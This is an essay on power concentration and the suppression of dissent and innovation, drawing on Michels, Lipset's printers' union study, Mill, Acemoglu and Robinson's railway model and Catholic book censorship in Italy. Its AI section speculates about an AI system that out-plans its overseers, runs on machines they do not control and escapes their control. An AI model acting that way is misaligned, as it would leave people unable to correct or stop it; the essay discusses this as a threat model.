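# Concentrated power, the suppression of dissent and innovation, and who would control advanced AI

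## The claim about dominant groups and the question it raises about AI

A long tradition in political thought holds that power collects in the hands of a few people, who use it to hold back anyone who thinks or lives differently. This view is mostly used to explain why rulers in the past banned books, kept out machines or persecuted scholars. It also matters for the future, because companies are building artificial intelligence (AI) systems that do a growing share of intellectual work. If these systems come to outperform people at most of it, a great deal will depend on who controls them, or whether anyone does. History can help answer that question only if the view fits the historical record and its reasoning also applies to a technology that can act by itself.

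Four terms need fixed meanings, and an allotment society, a club whose members each rent a small garden plot, can illustrate all of them.

*Power concentration* means that a few people can impose their decisions on many others, who cannot remove or check them. Suppose three trustees hold the society's lease, allocate the plots and choose their own successors. Members can complain, but they cannot vote the trustees out or audit them.

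A *dominant group* consists of people who can reward or punish others for what they say or do. The trustees are one, since they decide who gets the plots with good soil. A group of long-standing members who hold no office, but lend tools to their friends and ignore everyone else, would be another. The term covers professions and majorities as well as rulers.

A *deviation* is an idea, technique or way of living that departs from what the dominant group accepts. A member deviates intellectually by arguing that the society's favourite weedkiller ruins the soil, and socially by letting her plot run wild. Calling something a deviation is not praise, since the member may be wrong about the weedkiller.

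*Suppression* is action that makes deviation rarer or less visible by banning or punishing it, withholding funds or posts, or frightening people into silence. Trustees who drop the critic's letters from the newsletter suppress her view. So do trustees who move her to a waterlogged plot as a warning to the other members. They do not suppress her if they hear her out and answer with a soil test, even if she loses the argument. Suppression is harder to identify when it involves funds or posts, because whoever hands them out must refuse somebody, and from outside a refusal on the merits looks much like one meant to silence.

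### The claim in four premises

The thinkers behind the claim each argued for part of it. The reconstruction below separates it into four premises so that readers can test each one alone.

1. Power gathers in few hands.
2. Its holders gain from suppressing deviation.
3. They are able to suppress it.
4. The result is less innovation and less dissent.

Any of these premises can be false while the others are true. A ruler with no rivals may profit from new inventions and so have no motive to block them. He may have a motive but lack the means, for example because the printer he wants to silence lives in another country. Or he may silence people whose ideas turn up elsewhere, so that society loses little. Evidence for one premise is easily mistaken for evidence for the whole claim. If a ruler imprisons a chemist, that shows he had the means to do so, but not that he gained by it or that chemistry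 slowed down.

### From delegation to oligarchy

The best-known argument that power gathers in few hands comes from *Political Parties* (1911) by Robert Michels, a German-born sociologist. He studied socialist parties and trade unions, above all the German Social Democratic Party, in which he had been active from 1902 to 1907, according to Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024). These organisations existed to give ordinary workers power, so if a few leaders ran them too, democratic intentions were evidently not enough to keep power from concentrating.

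*Oligarchy* (Michels, 1970), a reprint of long extracts from Michels's book, starts from a premise his comrades accepted, that a worker alone is defenceless against an employer and so workers must organise. But the members of a large organisation cannot run it by discussion. A thousand people are hard to assemble regularly, and no orator could make himself heard by ten thousand. Members therefore appoint delegates, whom they control closely at first. Among Italian farm labourers, the chief of a league had to be elected by four-fifths of the votes, and a negotiator needed written authority signed by every member before opening wage talks. Many early English unions chose delegates by rotation or by lot.

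As the work grows, these methods stop working. Law, finance and parliamentary business take skills that most members lack and have no time to learn, so the organisation starts to train specialists. The German party helped to run a school for officials in Berlin from 1906. Of the 141 students Michels counted, 101 already worked for the movement or found a post in it directly after the course, and the other 40 went back to manual labour. Specialists are hard to replace, and Michels thought this was the main source of a leader's power. He thought leaders used this power when they threatened to resign. In May 1906, 24 of the 27 socialist deputies in the Italian parliament gave up their seats after a quarrel with the rank and file over a general strike, and voters re-elected all but three of them.

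Leaders who control posts and information can then protect their position. Michels reported that in parts of Germany they took turns nominating one another as delegates to party congresses, often without the members noticing. They made colleagues they suspected of rebellion give up independent journals and write for the party's official publications. When a Young Socialist movement arose, the leaders at first distrusted it, then took charge of it through a committee on which the party and the unions held eight seats and the young socialists four. Most supporters took no part. Michels estimated that between a tenth and a thirtieth of the party's voters were enrolled members, and far fewer came to meetings. He summarized his argument as "Who says organization, says oligarchy" and called it the "iron law of oligarchy" (rule by a few).

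The treatment of the journals is also evidence about motive. Michels thought the contest between established leaders and ambitious newcomers constantly threatened freedom of speech and thought inside any well-organised party. He expected more freedom in the state at large, where rival parties keep clashing and must tolerate one another to some extent.

Some of his explanations are hard to reconcile with the idea of a law. He attributed part of the German leaders' hold to a national habit of obedience inherited from the Prussian drill-sergeant, and he observed that Italian socialists often let young men run their party and French socialists let independent writers do so. If national habits matter that much, organisation alone does not determine the result. He also argued from examples he had collected and did not count how often leaders lost. Jacobin, in a critical reassessment, still grants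 him "at least a tendency" for professional functionaries to dominate large parties.

### The printers who kept two parties

Seymour Martin Lipset, an American sociologist, came to Michels through student politics, puzzled that socialist movements so often failed to democratise a society once they held power. He then noticed an exception in the International Typographical Union, the printers' union of North America, which had two standing parties that contested regular elections and sometimes replaced each other in office. Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman studied the union in *Union Democracy* (1956). They sampled whole printing shops in New York and interviewed ordinary members, shop chairmen and the leaders of both parties, to compare men of similar background working in different surroundings (Lipset, 1988). The basic sample was only 434 men, yet the differences between shops were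 large and consistent.

*Union Democracy Reexamined* (Levi, Olson and colleagues, 2008) lists the conditions that the three sociologists credited with keeping the two parties alive. Printers were skilled and educated, their incomes differed little, and union officers earned hardly more than the members. Local branches had a good deal of autonomy. Printers also spent their free time together, and *Union Democracy as a Foundation for a Participatory Society* (Langford, 2015) adds that their clubs and informal groups spread union news and trained future leaders. Each condition interrupts Michels's sequence at some point. Educated members can judge an expert's work. An officer who loses little by going back to the print shop has less reason to cling to his post. Independent branches offer positions that the national leaders do not hand out, and clubs pass on news that those leaders do not edit.

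Lipset concluded that the iron law "was not made of iron". But he and his co-authors were much gloomier about other organisations. They knew of no other North American union with such a party system, and thought the printers' circumstances so peculiar that they called the implications "almost as pessimistic as those postulated by Robert Michels". Their method also limits what the case can teach. According to AcaWiki's *Union democracy*, a summary of the book, they mostly compared factors two at a time and so could not precisely estimate how much each contributed. Levi and colleagues report that a sociologist named Stratton re-analysed the union in 1989 and found that it too had drifted towards oligarchy.

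Strauss's later survey of the field, *Union Democracy* (1991), points to a different failing, the printers' poor record on admitting women and minorities. The similarity among members that helped their democracy work may also have helped keep other people out. Strauss prefers to judge a union by how much people suffer for attempting opposition. A union can hold every election its rules require while its critics get worse job assignments. By the definitions above, that is suppression, even though the union's constitution is democratic.

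Research on other unions supports Michels's claim as a strong tendency but not as a law. J. David Edelstein and Malcolm Warner examined 51 American and 31 British unions between 1949 and 1966 and found that sitting officers rarely lost. Where real opposition survived, it was supported by regional bodies with their own power and by rules that limited national officials. Levi and colleagues add the example of dockworkers on the American West Coast, who kept control of their union even after container shipping had cut its membership and transformed the work. As Langford recounts, the sociologist Alvin Gouldner raised a more basic objection in 1955. He argued that oligarchy can keep coming back only because people keep rebuilding democracy, and that Michels had chosen to focus on one half of this cycle.

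### What silencing costs the listeners

Silencing critics harms the critics, but it takes a further argument to show that it harms everyone else. The classic one is by the English philosopher John Stuart Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859). Mill denied that a people has any right to use coercion to control the expression of opinion, directly or through its government. Even if everyone but one person agreed, he argued, they would be no more justified in silencing that person than that person would be in silencing them.

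Mill's reason was that silencing an opinion robs the whole human race, including later generations, and robs those who reject the opinion even more than those who hold it. If an opinion were a private possession, he wrote, it would make some difference whether a few people lost it or many.

Suppressing an opinion harms the people who reject it more than the people who hold it. Those who hold it can keep doing so in silence, but those who reject it lose the chance to find out that they are wrong or, if they are right, to work out why. The same reasoning applies to techniques. If the trustees forbid a trial plot without weedkiller, the gardeners who spray lose the most, because they would have learned the most from it.

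Mill thought coercion even more harmful when public opinion supports it, so he aimed his argument at majorities as much as at governments. The argument leaves a large gap in the case that suppression reduces innovation and dissent, because it identifies a loss and the people who suffer it but gives no way to measure the loss. Only actual cases can show its size, since a society might silence many opinions and still invent a great deal if the people it silenced had few useful ideas or if its rulers paid well for the inventions they liked.

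### Two opposite inferences about AI

People who accept all four premises can draw contrary conclusions from them about advanced AI.

The more familiar conclusion is that AI will be another tool for the few who hold power. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs follow the sociologist Max Weber in defining power as an actor's ability to get the outcomes it wants even when others resist. They call a concentration of power "extreme" only when AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire power, that actor or group uses it to severely disempower most people, and the arrangement becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

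A few companies already dominate the supply chain for advanced AI. According to Stead and Hobbs, Nvidia accounted for 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two-thirds of the computing capacity for AI. A dominant supplier is still some way from being a ruler. The more important step in the argument is that rulers and company heads have always needed other people to work, fight and administer, which gave those people a stake in how things ran. Automation could remove that need, and the stake with it. This could happen suddenly, through a coup carried out with AI, or gradually, as people lost bargaining power. Either way, the few in control would find suppression easier.

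The contrary conclusion is that AI will be the first deviant too capable to suppress, where "deviant" still means something that reaches conclusions or takes actions the dominant group does not accept. Every method of suppression relies on some hold over the deviant. Officials can ban a book because they can find the printer, and a university can punish a scholar by refusing a post because the scholar needs a salary. If a system could out-plan its overseers, run on machines they did not control and do without their money, they would have very little to threaten it with. One could welcome this, since a truthful system that no censor could switch off would let Mill's listeners hear what censors had kept from them. But one could just as easily fear it, because a system that is hard to suppress is not necessarily right or benevolent, and dissenters would be as unable to correct it as rulers.

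The disagreement is about whether the owners of AI systems can keep them obedient as the systems become more capable. Obedient AI would make its owners better able to suppress dissent and innovation, but if they lose control of it, no human group will keep that ability. Both could also happen in sequence, with AI serving a small group for a while and then escaping its control.

A third possibility is that control of AI is distributed broadly among many people and institutions, so that no small group can direct it alone and together they can still correct or stop it. The union studies suggest that control could be spread within each organisation, as it was among the printers, or that a few people could run each organisation while many organisations held one another in check. Langford notes that Lipset, Trow and Coleman believed even oligarchic unions helped to keep the wider society democratic,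 because each was an independent base of power. Michels's difficulty applies to both arrangements, because people must organise and appoint delegates to share control of a complicated technology, and delegates who understand the technology will be hard to replace.

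## Railways and factories in Russia and Austria-Hungary

A new technique usually makes a country richer, and a ruler can collect more tax from a rich country than from a poor one, so it is not obvious why a ruler would suppress new techniques. The standard examples of rulers who did are the tsars of Russia and the emperors of Austria, who held back railways and factories in the early nineteenth century. *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2006) uses these cases to explain which rulers block new techniques and which allow them.

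### Fear of revolution in Vienna and St Petersburg

Francis I, who ruled the Habsburg lands (later Austria-Hungary) until 1835, was a young emperor during the French Revolution. His senior officials opposed large enterprises and tried to keep the population on the land because they believed factories would create an industrial working class that would spread revolutionary ideas. When Francis received plans for a steam railway, he refused them "lest revolution might come into the country", according to the historian Jerome Blum, whom Acemoglu and Robinson quote. The empire built its first steam line only after he died. The government of his chancellor, Metternich, kept the same policies until the revolution of 1848. The state then freed the peasants and began to promote industry vigorously.

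Nicholas I came to the Russian throne in 1825 amid the Decembrist revolt, an attempted coup by army officers. The historian W. E. Mosse argued that his government deliberately held back economic development because it understood that industry might bring social and political change. According to the economic historian Paul Gregory, the government feared that factories would gather revolution-minded workers in the cities, railways would let them move about, and schools would breed opposition to the monarchy. In a longer draft of their article, begun in 2000, Acemoglu and Robinson add that the finance minister, Count Kankrin, rejected railway proposals because they encouraged "frequent and useless travel, thus fostering the restless spirit of our age".

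Russia changed its policy after losing the Crimean War of 1853–56 to Britain, France and the Ottoman Empire. The next tsar, Alexander II, saw that backward technology left the country exposed. He began building railways on a large scale, freed the serfs and introduced a Western legal system. Industry then grew fast, and it endangered the throne as Nicholas's officials had feared. The boom ended in a wave of strikes in 1902 and 1903, and the new class of industrial workers helped bring about the revolution of 1905.

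In 1850 Russia and the Habsburg Empire were far behind their competitors in railways. Russia had 501 km and the Habsburg Empire 1,357 km, while Germany had 5,856 km, Britain 9,797 km and the United States 14,518 km. These figures come from Acemoglu and Robinson's *Political Losers as a Barrier to Economic Development* (2000), the paper in which they first set out their idea.

### Britain, Germany and the United States

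A landowning aristocracy controlled British politics when industrialisation began. It had reason to dislike the new towns and their manufacturers but did not try to stop them, which Acemoglu and Robinson attribute to the security of its position. The House of Lords protected landed interests until after 1906, and the aristocracy gave up power gradually, as the Reform Acts of 1832, 1867 and 1884 extended the vote. Many aristocrats also had money in trade, so they could profit from industry.

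In the first half of the nineteenth century, Prussia's landowners, the Junkers, opposed factories in the eastern provinces because they feared socialism, and the Prussian authorities were suspicious of railways. But from the 1850s the Junkers allied themselves with the rising industrialists in what became known as the coalition of "Iron and Rye". After German unification in 1871, Prussia held 17 of the 58 votes in the federal council, enough to block most national laws its conservative elite disliked. Tariffs later protected the Junkers' grain from foreign competition. Once the Junkers could expect to keep their power, they had less reason to fear factories.

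The United States industrialised with hardly any such class. In 1632 Charles I gave Lord Baltimore about 10 million acres in Maryland and almost complete legal authority over them. Baltimore planned great manors worked by tenants, but labour was so scarce that settlers could leave and start their own farms. By 1828, 56% of adult white men voted in the presidential election. Acemoglu and Robinson infer that American politicians faced enough competition for office that they would have risked losing it by blocking growth. Federal and state governments subsidised railways heavily.

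So both the securest elites and the least secure politicians accepted the new technology, and the rulers in between resisted it.

### Why half-secure rulers block

Acemoglu and Robinson (2002) first published a formal model of this pattern as a working paper. The model rests on the *political replacement effect*, their term for the tendency of rulers to block a useful change because it makes them more likely to lose power.

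They describe three ways a useful change could weaken a ruler's hold on power. It can enrich people outside the ruling group, who then spend their new wealth on competing for power. It can also make unrest harder to predict. Suppose a ruler has twelve regiments and twelve provinces, and knows that only three of the provinces are restless. He can send four regiments to each. If new factories then leave him unsure where trouble will start, he has to spread his army out, one regiment to a province. Finally, a ruler who has survived for years is probably well suited to the society he governs, and may be less suited to the one the change creates.

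In the model, a ruler decides whether to adopt a technology, and the citizens then decide whether to replace him. Replacing a ruler has a cost, which varies by chance and which nobody knows in advance. It can even be negative, for example if he is incompetent. Three quantities determine what happens:

- α (alpha) is the gain in output. If α = 1.1, the technology raises output by 10%.
- μ (mu) is *entrenchment*, or how costly it is to remove the ruler. At μ = 0 he has no advantage over a challenger.
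- γ (gamma) measures how much of his advantage the change erodes. A ruler who leaves things alone has an advantage of γμ, and one who adopts keeps only μ. If γ = 3, adopting costs him two-thirds of his advantage.

Citizens keep a ruler who has adopted unless replacing him has a negative cost, and the chance that they keep him works out at ½ + μ. If he has not adopted, they have a further reason to replace him, because any newcomer will bring in the technology and output will rise by α − 1. The chance that he survives is therefore ½ + γμ − (α − 1). A ruler who survives after adopting also taxes an economy that is α times as large. He adopts if

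αP[½ + μ] ≥ P[½ + γμ − (α − 1)].

P keeps each probability between 0 and 1 by replacing the expression in brackets with 1 if it is greater than 1 and with 0 if it is negative.

The table shows this calculation for a technology that raises output by 10% and reduces the ruler's advantage by two-thirds (α = 1.1, γ = 3).

| Entrenchment (μ) | Chance of survival if he adopts | That chance × 1.1 | Chance of survival if he blocks | Decision |
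|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.40 | adopts |
| 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 1.00 | blocks |
| 0.35 | 0.85 | 0.935 | 1.00 | blocks |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.00 | adopts |

A ruler with no advantage has none to lose by adopting the technology. If he refuses it, the citizens will probably replace him with someone who allows it, so he adopts it to stay in office. A fully secure ruler also adopts it, because he keeps power either way and gains the extra revenue. The ruler at μ = 0.2 is completely safe if nothing changes, but adopting the technology would bring a 30% risk of losing everything in return for 10% more income, so he blocks it. With these numbers, rulers block the technology whenever μ is between about 0.08 and 0.41. At μ = 0.2, it would have to raise output by about 24% before the ruler accepted it.

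Many rulers receive income that depends on holding power and does not grow with industry, such as income from serf labour. In the model, the larger this income is, the more they lose with their position and the more likely they are to block industry. An educated workforce makes them less likely to block it, because educated workers make industry more productive and so raise the reward for adopting it. Russian and Austrian landowners still lived off a largely feudal countryside, and most of their workers had little schooling.

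Acemoglu and Robinson assume in their model that γ is at least 1, so a new technology can reduce the ruler's advantage or leave it unchanged, but can't increase it. This assumption fits railways and factories better than it fits AI systems that help a government watch its citizens.

### Foreign enemies

A ruler can also lose his throne to a foreign army, and an invader is more likely to succeed against a backward country. In the extended model, a ruler who blocks a technology is safer from his own subjects but more vulnerable to invasion.

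A foreign threat can change the decision of the ruler at μ = 0.35, who blocks in peacetime. If he has a 50% chance of escaping conquest when he blocks and a 55% chance when he adopts, adopting is worth 1.1 × 0.85 × 0.55, or about 0.51, and blocking is worth 0.50, so he adopts. The ruler at μ = 0.2 has more to fear at home and would still block under the same threat. The threat narrows the range of μ in which rulers block from between 0.08 and 0.41 to between about 0.11 and 0.33.

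Besides Russia after the Crimean War, Acemoglu and Robinson's main example is Japan, where the Tokugawa shoguns had banned almost all overseas trade. Britain's victory over China in 1842 and the arrival of an American fleet in Tokyo Bay in 1853 convinced the Japanese elite that the country was in danger, and Japan began to industrialise. To stay in charge, the new government stripped the great feudal lords of their power, left much of industry to a few wealthy families close to the state, and copied the Prussian constitution, with an upper house reserved largely for the ruling elite. Military need can also make a ruler selective. The early Prussian state took an interest mainly in industry with military uses, and Soviet leaders later spared physics for similar reasons.

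### Lost power or lost income

An older explanation is that people block new techniques because they would lose money from them. The economist Mancur Olson and the economic historian Joel Mokyr both developed this idea at length, and Acemoglu and Robinson call it the *economic-losers hypothesis*. A craft guild whose members have spent years learning to weave by hand has good reason to want a weaving machine banned. A monopolist also has good reason to want a ban on a rival's better process.

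Acemoglu and Robinson raise two objections to the idea that people block new technology to protect their incomes. The first is that such people seldom succeed. The Luddites, skilled English textile workers who lost their work to machines, are the most famous opponents of mechanisation, and they failed to stop it. The second is that a group strong enough to ban a machine should also be strong enough to tax it. The group could then allow the machine, take a share of the gains and end up richer than before.

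A simple calculation based on their model shows when this second objection holds. Suppose a ruler makes 10 a year from an old process that he owns, could make 15 by taxing a rival's better one, and gets another 50 from holding power. If he is certain to stay in power, he gets 60 by blocking the rival and 65 by allowing it, so he allows it. Suppose instead that he has a 90% chance of staying in power if he blocks the rival and only 60% if he allows it. If he loses power, he still gets the 10 from the old process if he blocked the new one, but nothing if he allowed it. Blocking is then worth 55 on average and allowing is worth 39, so he blocks the rival.

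Nobody can easily buy the ruler off either. The winners could promise to compensate him after he loses power, but by then he could not make them pay. In this account, losing power therefore matters more to him than losing income, which he could recover by taxing the winners if he stayed in power.

The argument is weaker when the improvement is small. If taxing the rival brought in only 8, even a perfectly secure ruler would keep his own 10 and block the rival. The argument also assumes that rulers can tax new industries efficiently, which was difficult for a state with few officials.

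Comparing Britain with Russia doesn't settle whether landowners resisted industry to protect their power or their income, because both explanations largely predict that British landowners would accept industry and Russian ones would resist it. Acemoglu and Robinson count British landowners as economic losers who accepted industry because their power was safe. But they also note that real land rents and prices in Britain rose in the first half of the nineteenth century and fell only from the 1870s, so many landowners were getting richer during the decades when they might have stopped the factories. Russian landowners, who depended on serfs and had few commercial interests, stood to lose income as well as power.

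The two explanations can also both be true. A guild that cannot ban a machine itself may still riot to protect its income, and a ruler who fears losing his throne may then ban the machine to keep the peace.

### The railways Nicholas built

Historians of Russian railways give Nicholas a better record than Acemoglu and Robinson do. Russia built at least two railway lines during his reign, but Acemoglu and Robinson write that it built only one. According to Shirres (2015), in *History of Russian Railways Part 1*, an Austrian engineer named Franz von Gerstner persuaded Nicholas in 1836 to authorise a demonstration line from St Petersburg to the summer palace at Tsarskoe Selo. It opened in October 1837 and carried 726,000 passengers in its first year. The line was 23 km long, less than a twentieth of the 501 km of railway that Acemoglu and Robinson themselves record for 1850.

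The second was the roughly 400-mile line between St Petersburg and Moscow. The Worthy House's *Russia Enters the Railway Age* (2025), a review of a history of the line by Richard Mowbray Haywood, describes the railway as one of the most advanced in the world when it was finished. Haywood argues that Russia under Nicholas was more interested in modernisation, and more open to it, than people usually suppose.

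The motives of the opponents are also in doubt. Kolpakov, in *Polemics of the 1830-1840s on Railway Transport Role*, examined what leading political figures said at the time and found that opponents cited the huge investment required and doubted railways would be efficient. Shirres mentions worries about long distances and harsh winters. These were reasonable objections in a poor, cold and very large country. They do not rule out fear of revolution, since an official who feared it might well have preferred to talk about cost.

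There is some direct evidence of that fear. Russia's Presidential Library quotes an 1898 history of the railways, according to which most statesmen at the time of the dispute saw "something revolutionary" in them and expected them to destroy some people's livelihoods and even to shake the independence of the state. However, the history was written some sixty years after the dispute. It also supports the economic-losers hypothesis, because it mentions lost earnings as well as political danger. Nicholas ended the argument in March 1836 by ordering the Tsarskoe Selo line to go ahead.

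That decision fits poorly with a model in which a single ruler makes the choice, because here the ruler was bolder than many of his advisers. Still, his government turned down several proposals for a line between the two capitals in the late 1830s before agreeing to build one, so it seems fairer to say that Nicholas delayed railways than that he blocked them. Haywood's evidence concerns railways, and a tsar who wanted a fast line between his capitals might still have distrusted factories.

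The Habsburg case is better supported, because Francis gave his reason. But he did not keep out every kind of railway, since Gerstner had already built a horse-drawn line from Linz to Budweis. And the 1,357 km of track in 1850 was built within fifteen years of Francis's death, mostly under a government that had supposedly kept his policy. Blum thought the greatest barrier to development was the traditional economic system as a whole, and described Francis as its chief supporter. That explanation gives less weight to Francis's own fear.

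Germany is harder for the theory to explain. By Acemoglu and Robinson's account, its landowners became secure only after 1850, when they allied with the industrialists. Yet in 1850 Germany already had more than four times as much track as the Habsburg Empire. Either the Prussian elite's hostility did not stop railways, or Prussia could not decide whether the other German states built them, and neither explanation depends on how entrenched the landowners were.

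The timing of industrial growth raises a similar doubt. Acemoglu and Robinson reproduce the economic historian Paul Bairoch's estimates of industrial output per person, on a scale where Britain in 1900 equals 100. In 1860 Germany stood at 15, Austria-Hungary at 11 and Russia at 8. By 1913 the figures were 85, 32 and 20. Most of the gap with Germany opened after the Austrian and Russian governments had begun to encourage industry. Rulers' resistance before the 1850s may have had delayed effects, such as fewer schools and trained workers, but it cannot explain the whole gap.

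### Measuring how secure a ruler is

The model predicts that blocking rises and then falls as rulers become more secure. Testing this is hard because it requires measuring μ without knowing whether the ruler blocked anything. In Russia, no policy could go ahead without Nicholas's agreement, and he appointed every minister himself. British landowners had to extend the vote three times, and in 1846 they lost the Corn Laws, which had protected them from cheap foreign grain. Someone who knew only these facts might well have judged the tsar more secure than the landowners and so predicted the wrong outcome.

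Acemoglu and Robinson could answer that μ measures the risk of losing power, not how much power someone has. An autocrat with immense power can fear a coup, as Nicholas had reason to after the Decembrist revolt, and an aristocracy with modest power can feel safe. The distinction is sound, but they already knew the outcome when they judged who was secure.

In Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, Russia's defeat in the Crimean War could have pushed policy either way. They present the defeat as an external threat that pushed Russia towards industry, and they also suggest that it lowered μ by making the monarchy less secure. In the worked example, the ruler would keep blocking if μ fell from 0.3 to 0.2. A fall from 0.5 to 0.3 would make him start to block, and only a fall below about 0.08 would make him adopt. Russia's change of course is therefore weak evidence that the theory is right about the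 effect of security.

Acemoglu and Robinson call their reading of these countries "necessarily speculative" and ask for numerical measures of political competition and of elites' attitudes to technology. A fair measure of how secure rulers were would use only what people knew before each decision, such as how often rulers of similar states had lost their thrones in the previous fifty years. Without such a measure, the railway cases are good evidence that some rulers and officials feared new technology for political reasons, but much weaker evidence that half-secure rulers are the most likely to block it.

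## Catholic censorship and scholarship in Italy

Catholic censorship in Italy is better evidence than the railway cases of how much a society loses when its rulers act on their fear of something new, because the Church kept lists of the books it banned. Economists have matched those lists with library catalogues to estimate how the bans affected printing and scholarship.

### The Index of Forbidden Books

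After 1517 the printing press helped Martin Luther and his followers spread Protestant ideas across Europe, and Catholic authorities responded with lists of forbidden books. The University of Paris issued the first formal list in 1544. Louvain, Venice and the Inquisitions (Church courts for heresy) of Spain and Portugal soon issued their own. Pope Paul IV published the first Roman list in 1559. It condemned about 1,000 writings, more than half of which contained nothing against religion and were banned only because their authors had left the Catholic faith, according to *Freedom of the Press?* (Becker, Pino and Vidal-Robert, 2021). Printers and booksellers protested that the list was too strict, and in 1564 a papal commission replaced it with a revised list, the *Index Librorum Prohibitorum* (Index of Forbidden Books), which also set out general rules on what to ban. The last edition of the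 Index appeared in 1948.

*Catholic Censorship and the Demise of Knowledge Production in Early Modern Italy* (Blasutto and de la Croix, 2023) describes the three parts of the Index. The first named heretics and banned everything they had written or would write. The second banned particular books by authors who still belonged to the Church, and the third covered anonymous works.

The consequences for listed authors varied widely. The Church burned the philosopher Giordano Bruno at the stake in 1600. It listed the poet John Barclay in 1608 for satirising Jesuit schools, but the Pope later invited him to Rome, where he lived and published until his death. Bernardino Ciaffoni had been dead for 17 years when the Church banned his work in 1701. One professor at Padua had several books on the list even though he sat on the Congregation of the Index, the body that managed it.

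Printers and readers faced penalties too. Venetian officials searched for banned books at the customs house and in shops and warehouses, then fined the owners and burned the books. Readers risked excommunication and the loss of their property. Sometimes a censor defaced only the author's name. The history website Not Even Past describes surviving books of natural history and medicine in which someone used a pen to turn names into nonsense, including that of the naturalist Conrad Gesner.

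Rome held that the Index applied to all Catholics but depended on local rulers to enforce it. Portugal and Bavaria adopted it by royal edict, France and most of Germany did not, and Spain kept its own lists. Italy was divided into several states, and censors there never caught everything. In *Beyond Sarpi*, McMahon and Marcus (2026) study Italians who read prohibited books about the Council of Trent, which had worked on the Index. *The Index of Prohibited Books*, a Catholic Herald review of a history by Robin Vose, describes the censors' struggle to keep up with the presses as hopeless.

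The most famous victim is the astronomer Galileo Galilei, who defended Nicolaus Copernicus's theory that the Earth moves round the Sun. The Church had once been receptive to the theory. Pope Clement VII liked it when he heard about it in 1533, and senior clergy urged Copernicus to publish, partly because his system gave more accurate astronomical calculations. In 1616, however, the Church declared the theory absurd and heretical and blacklisted Copernicus's writings. In 1633 it forced Galileo to recant. It also confined him, banned his books and objected to his support for atomism, the idea that matter consists of indivisible particles.

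Unlike the foreign threat to Japan, the Protestant threat made the Church less tolerant of new ideas. A likely reason is that Japan needed foreign techniques to resist foreign armies, whereas the Church's rivals were winning people over with printed ideas, so banning books looked like a defence.

### Three and a half centuries of Italian scholars

Galileo was exceptional, so his trial is weak evidence of how censorship affected the average professor. Blasutto and de la Croix therefore collected the names of people who belonged to Italian universities and academies (learned societies) between 1400 and 1750. Of these, 2,944 have at least one publication in WorldCat, a combined catalogue of thousands of libraries worldwide. The researchers counted each scholar's publications, including separate editions of the same work and posthumous editions, and used the total as a measure of quality. They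 then checked which scholars appeared in the lists of forbidden books.

The table gives medians, so half the scholars in each group had more publications than the figure shown. The figures for censored Italians are converted from the logarithms that Blasutto and de la Croix report.

| Period | Italy, all scholars | Great Britain and Ireland | Share of Italians censored | Censored Italians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
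| 1400–69 | 72 | 15 | 7% | about 2,280 |
| 1470–1539 | 93 | 77 | 11% | about 1,180 |
| 1540–1609 | 73 | 146 | 8% | about 880 |
| 1610–79 | 40 | 210 | 7% | about 240 |
| 1680–1749 | 27 | 137 | 5% | about 170 |

Between 1470–1539 and 1680–1749, the median fell from 93 to 27 in Italy and rose from 77 to 137 in Great Britain and Ireland. The early British figures come from few people, only 57 in 1470–1539. The number of published scholars in Italy nearly doubled, so its median may also have fallen because universities and academies admitted weaker scholars. To check this, Blasutto and de la Croix looked only at scholars with long Wikipedia entries, and Italy still lost ground to the rest of Europe.

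In 1470–1539 the censored authors' median on this measure was nearly 13 times that of all Italian scholars. Most of them had written before any Index existed, so they could not have adapted to it. By 1680–1749 the censored authors' median was only about six times as high, and the Church was censoring a smaller share of scholars. Blasutto and de la Croix think the most gifted people had moved to safe subjects. They mention Michelangelo Ricci (1619–82), a capable mathematician who left the field and became an authority on canon law, although his career alone doesn't prove that he did so out of caution.

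Censors were more likely to notice a widely read book, so they may have banned famous authors more often than obscure ones with the same opinions. That would also help explain the high early figures, and it would mean that the figures exaggerate how much better unorthodox work was.

### How censorship spreads through a generation

Blasutto and de la Croix built a model to estimate what would have happened without the Index. In the model, books pass knowledge from one generation to the next. A book is conformist if it agrees with Church doctrine and non-conformist otherwise. For example, a geometry textbook would be conformist, but a book that used infinitesimals, the infinitely small quantities from which calculus grew, would not.

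A generation in the model lasts 70 years and goes through four steps:

1. Authors read the books they can afford. The mix of conformist and non-conformist books depends on what the previous generation printed.
2. Each author keeps the best idea from each kind of book. The more books of one kind there are, the better the best idea in them is likely to be.
3. The author adds new ideas, whose quality depends on that reading, and drafts one book of each kind.
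4. A printer compares the two drafts of the first author he meets, chooses the more profitable one and stays in that line of business. By the model's estimate, a non-conformist book sells for only half the price of an equally good conformist one, so it has to be much better to win.

Censors remove some non-conformist books before the next generation can read them. Authors then have less non-conformist work to learn from and write worse non-conformist drafts, so more printers choose conformist books. The following generation inherits even fewer non-conformist books.

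Let *m* be the share of authors whose printed work is non-conformist and β (beta) the fraction of non-conformist books that censors remove. The share in the next generation is then

(1 − β)m² / [(1 − β)m² + (1 − m)²].

The shares are squared because a large share both reflects the good quality of this generation's non-conformist work and gives the next generation more of that work to read.

Without censorship, a share above 50% grows and a share below 50% shrinks. The estimated rate of censorship, 18%, raises this tipping point to about 55%. Blasutto and de la Croix put the share in 1470–1539 at 52%, so censorship was enough to turn growth into decline. Starting from 51.5%, which is consistent with their rounded results, the formula gives these shares:

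| Period | No censorship | 18% censored |
|---|---|---|
| 1470–1539 | 51.5% | 51.5% |
| 1540–1609 | 53% | 48% |
| 1610–79 | 56% | 41% |
| 1680–1749 | 62% | 29% |

The fall from 52% to 29% is therefore an output of the model, since nobody sorted the scholars' books into the two kinds and counted them. Blasutto and de la Croix did count banned authors. If censors ban 18% of non-conformist authors, the model implies that they ban about 9% of all authors at the start and 5% at the end. The actual figures are 11% and 5%.

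The result is sensitive to the starting share. If the share of non-conformist work had been 48% in 1470–1539 and nothing else in the formula changed, it would have fallen to about 35% by 1680–1749 even without censorship. Distinguishing 48% from 52% would require very good data.

### Why 43% does not mean 43% more books

Blasutto and de la Croix conclude that without censorship, the average logarithm of publications per scholar in 1680–1749 would have been 6.0 instead of 4.2, or 43% higher. These logarithms correspond to about 400 and 67 publications, so a 43% increase in the logarithm here means about six times as many publications.

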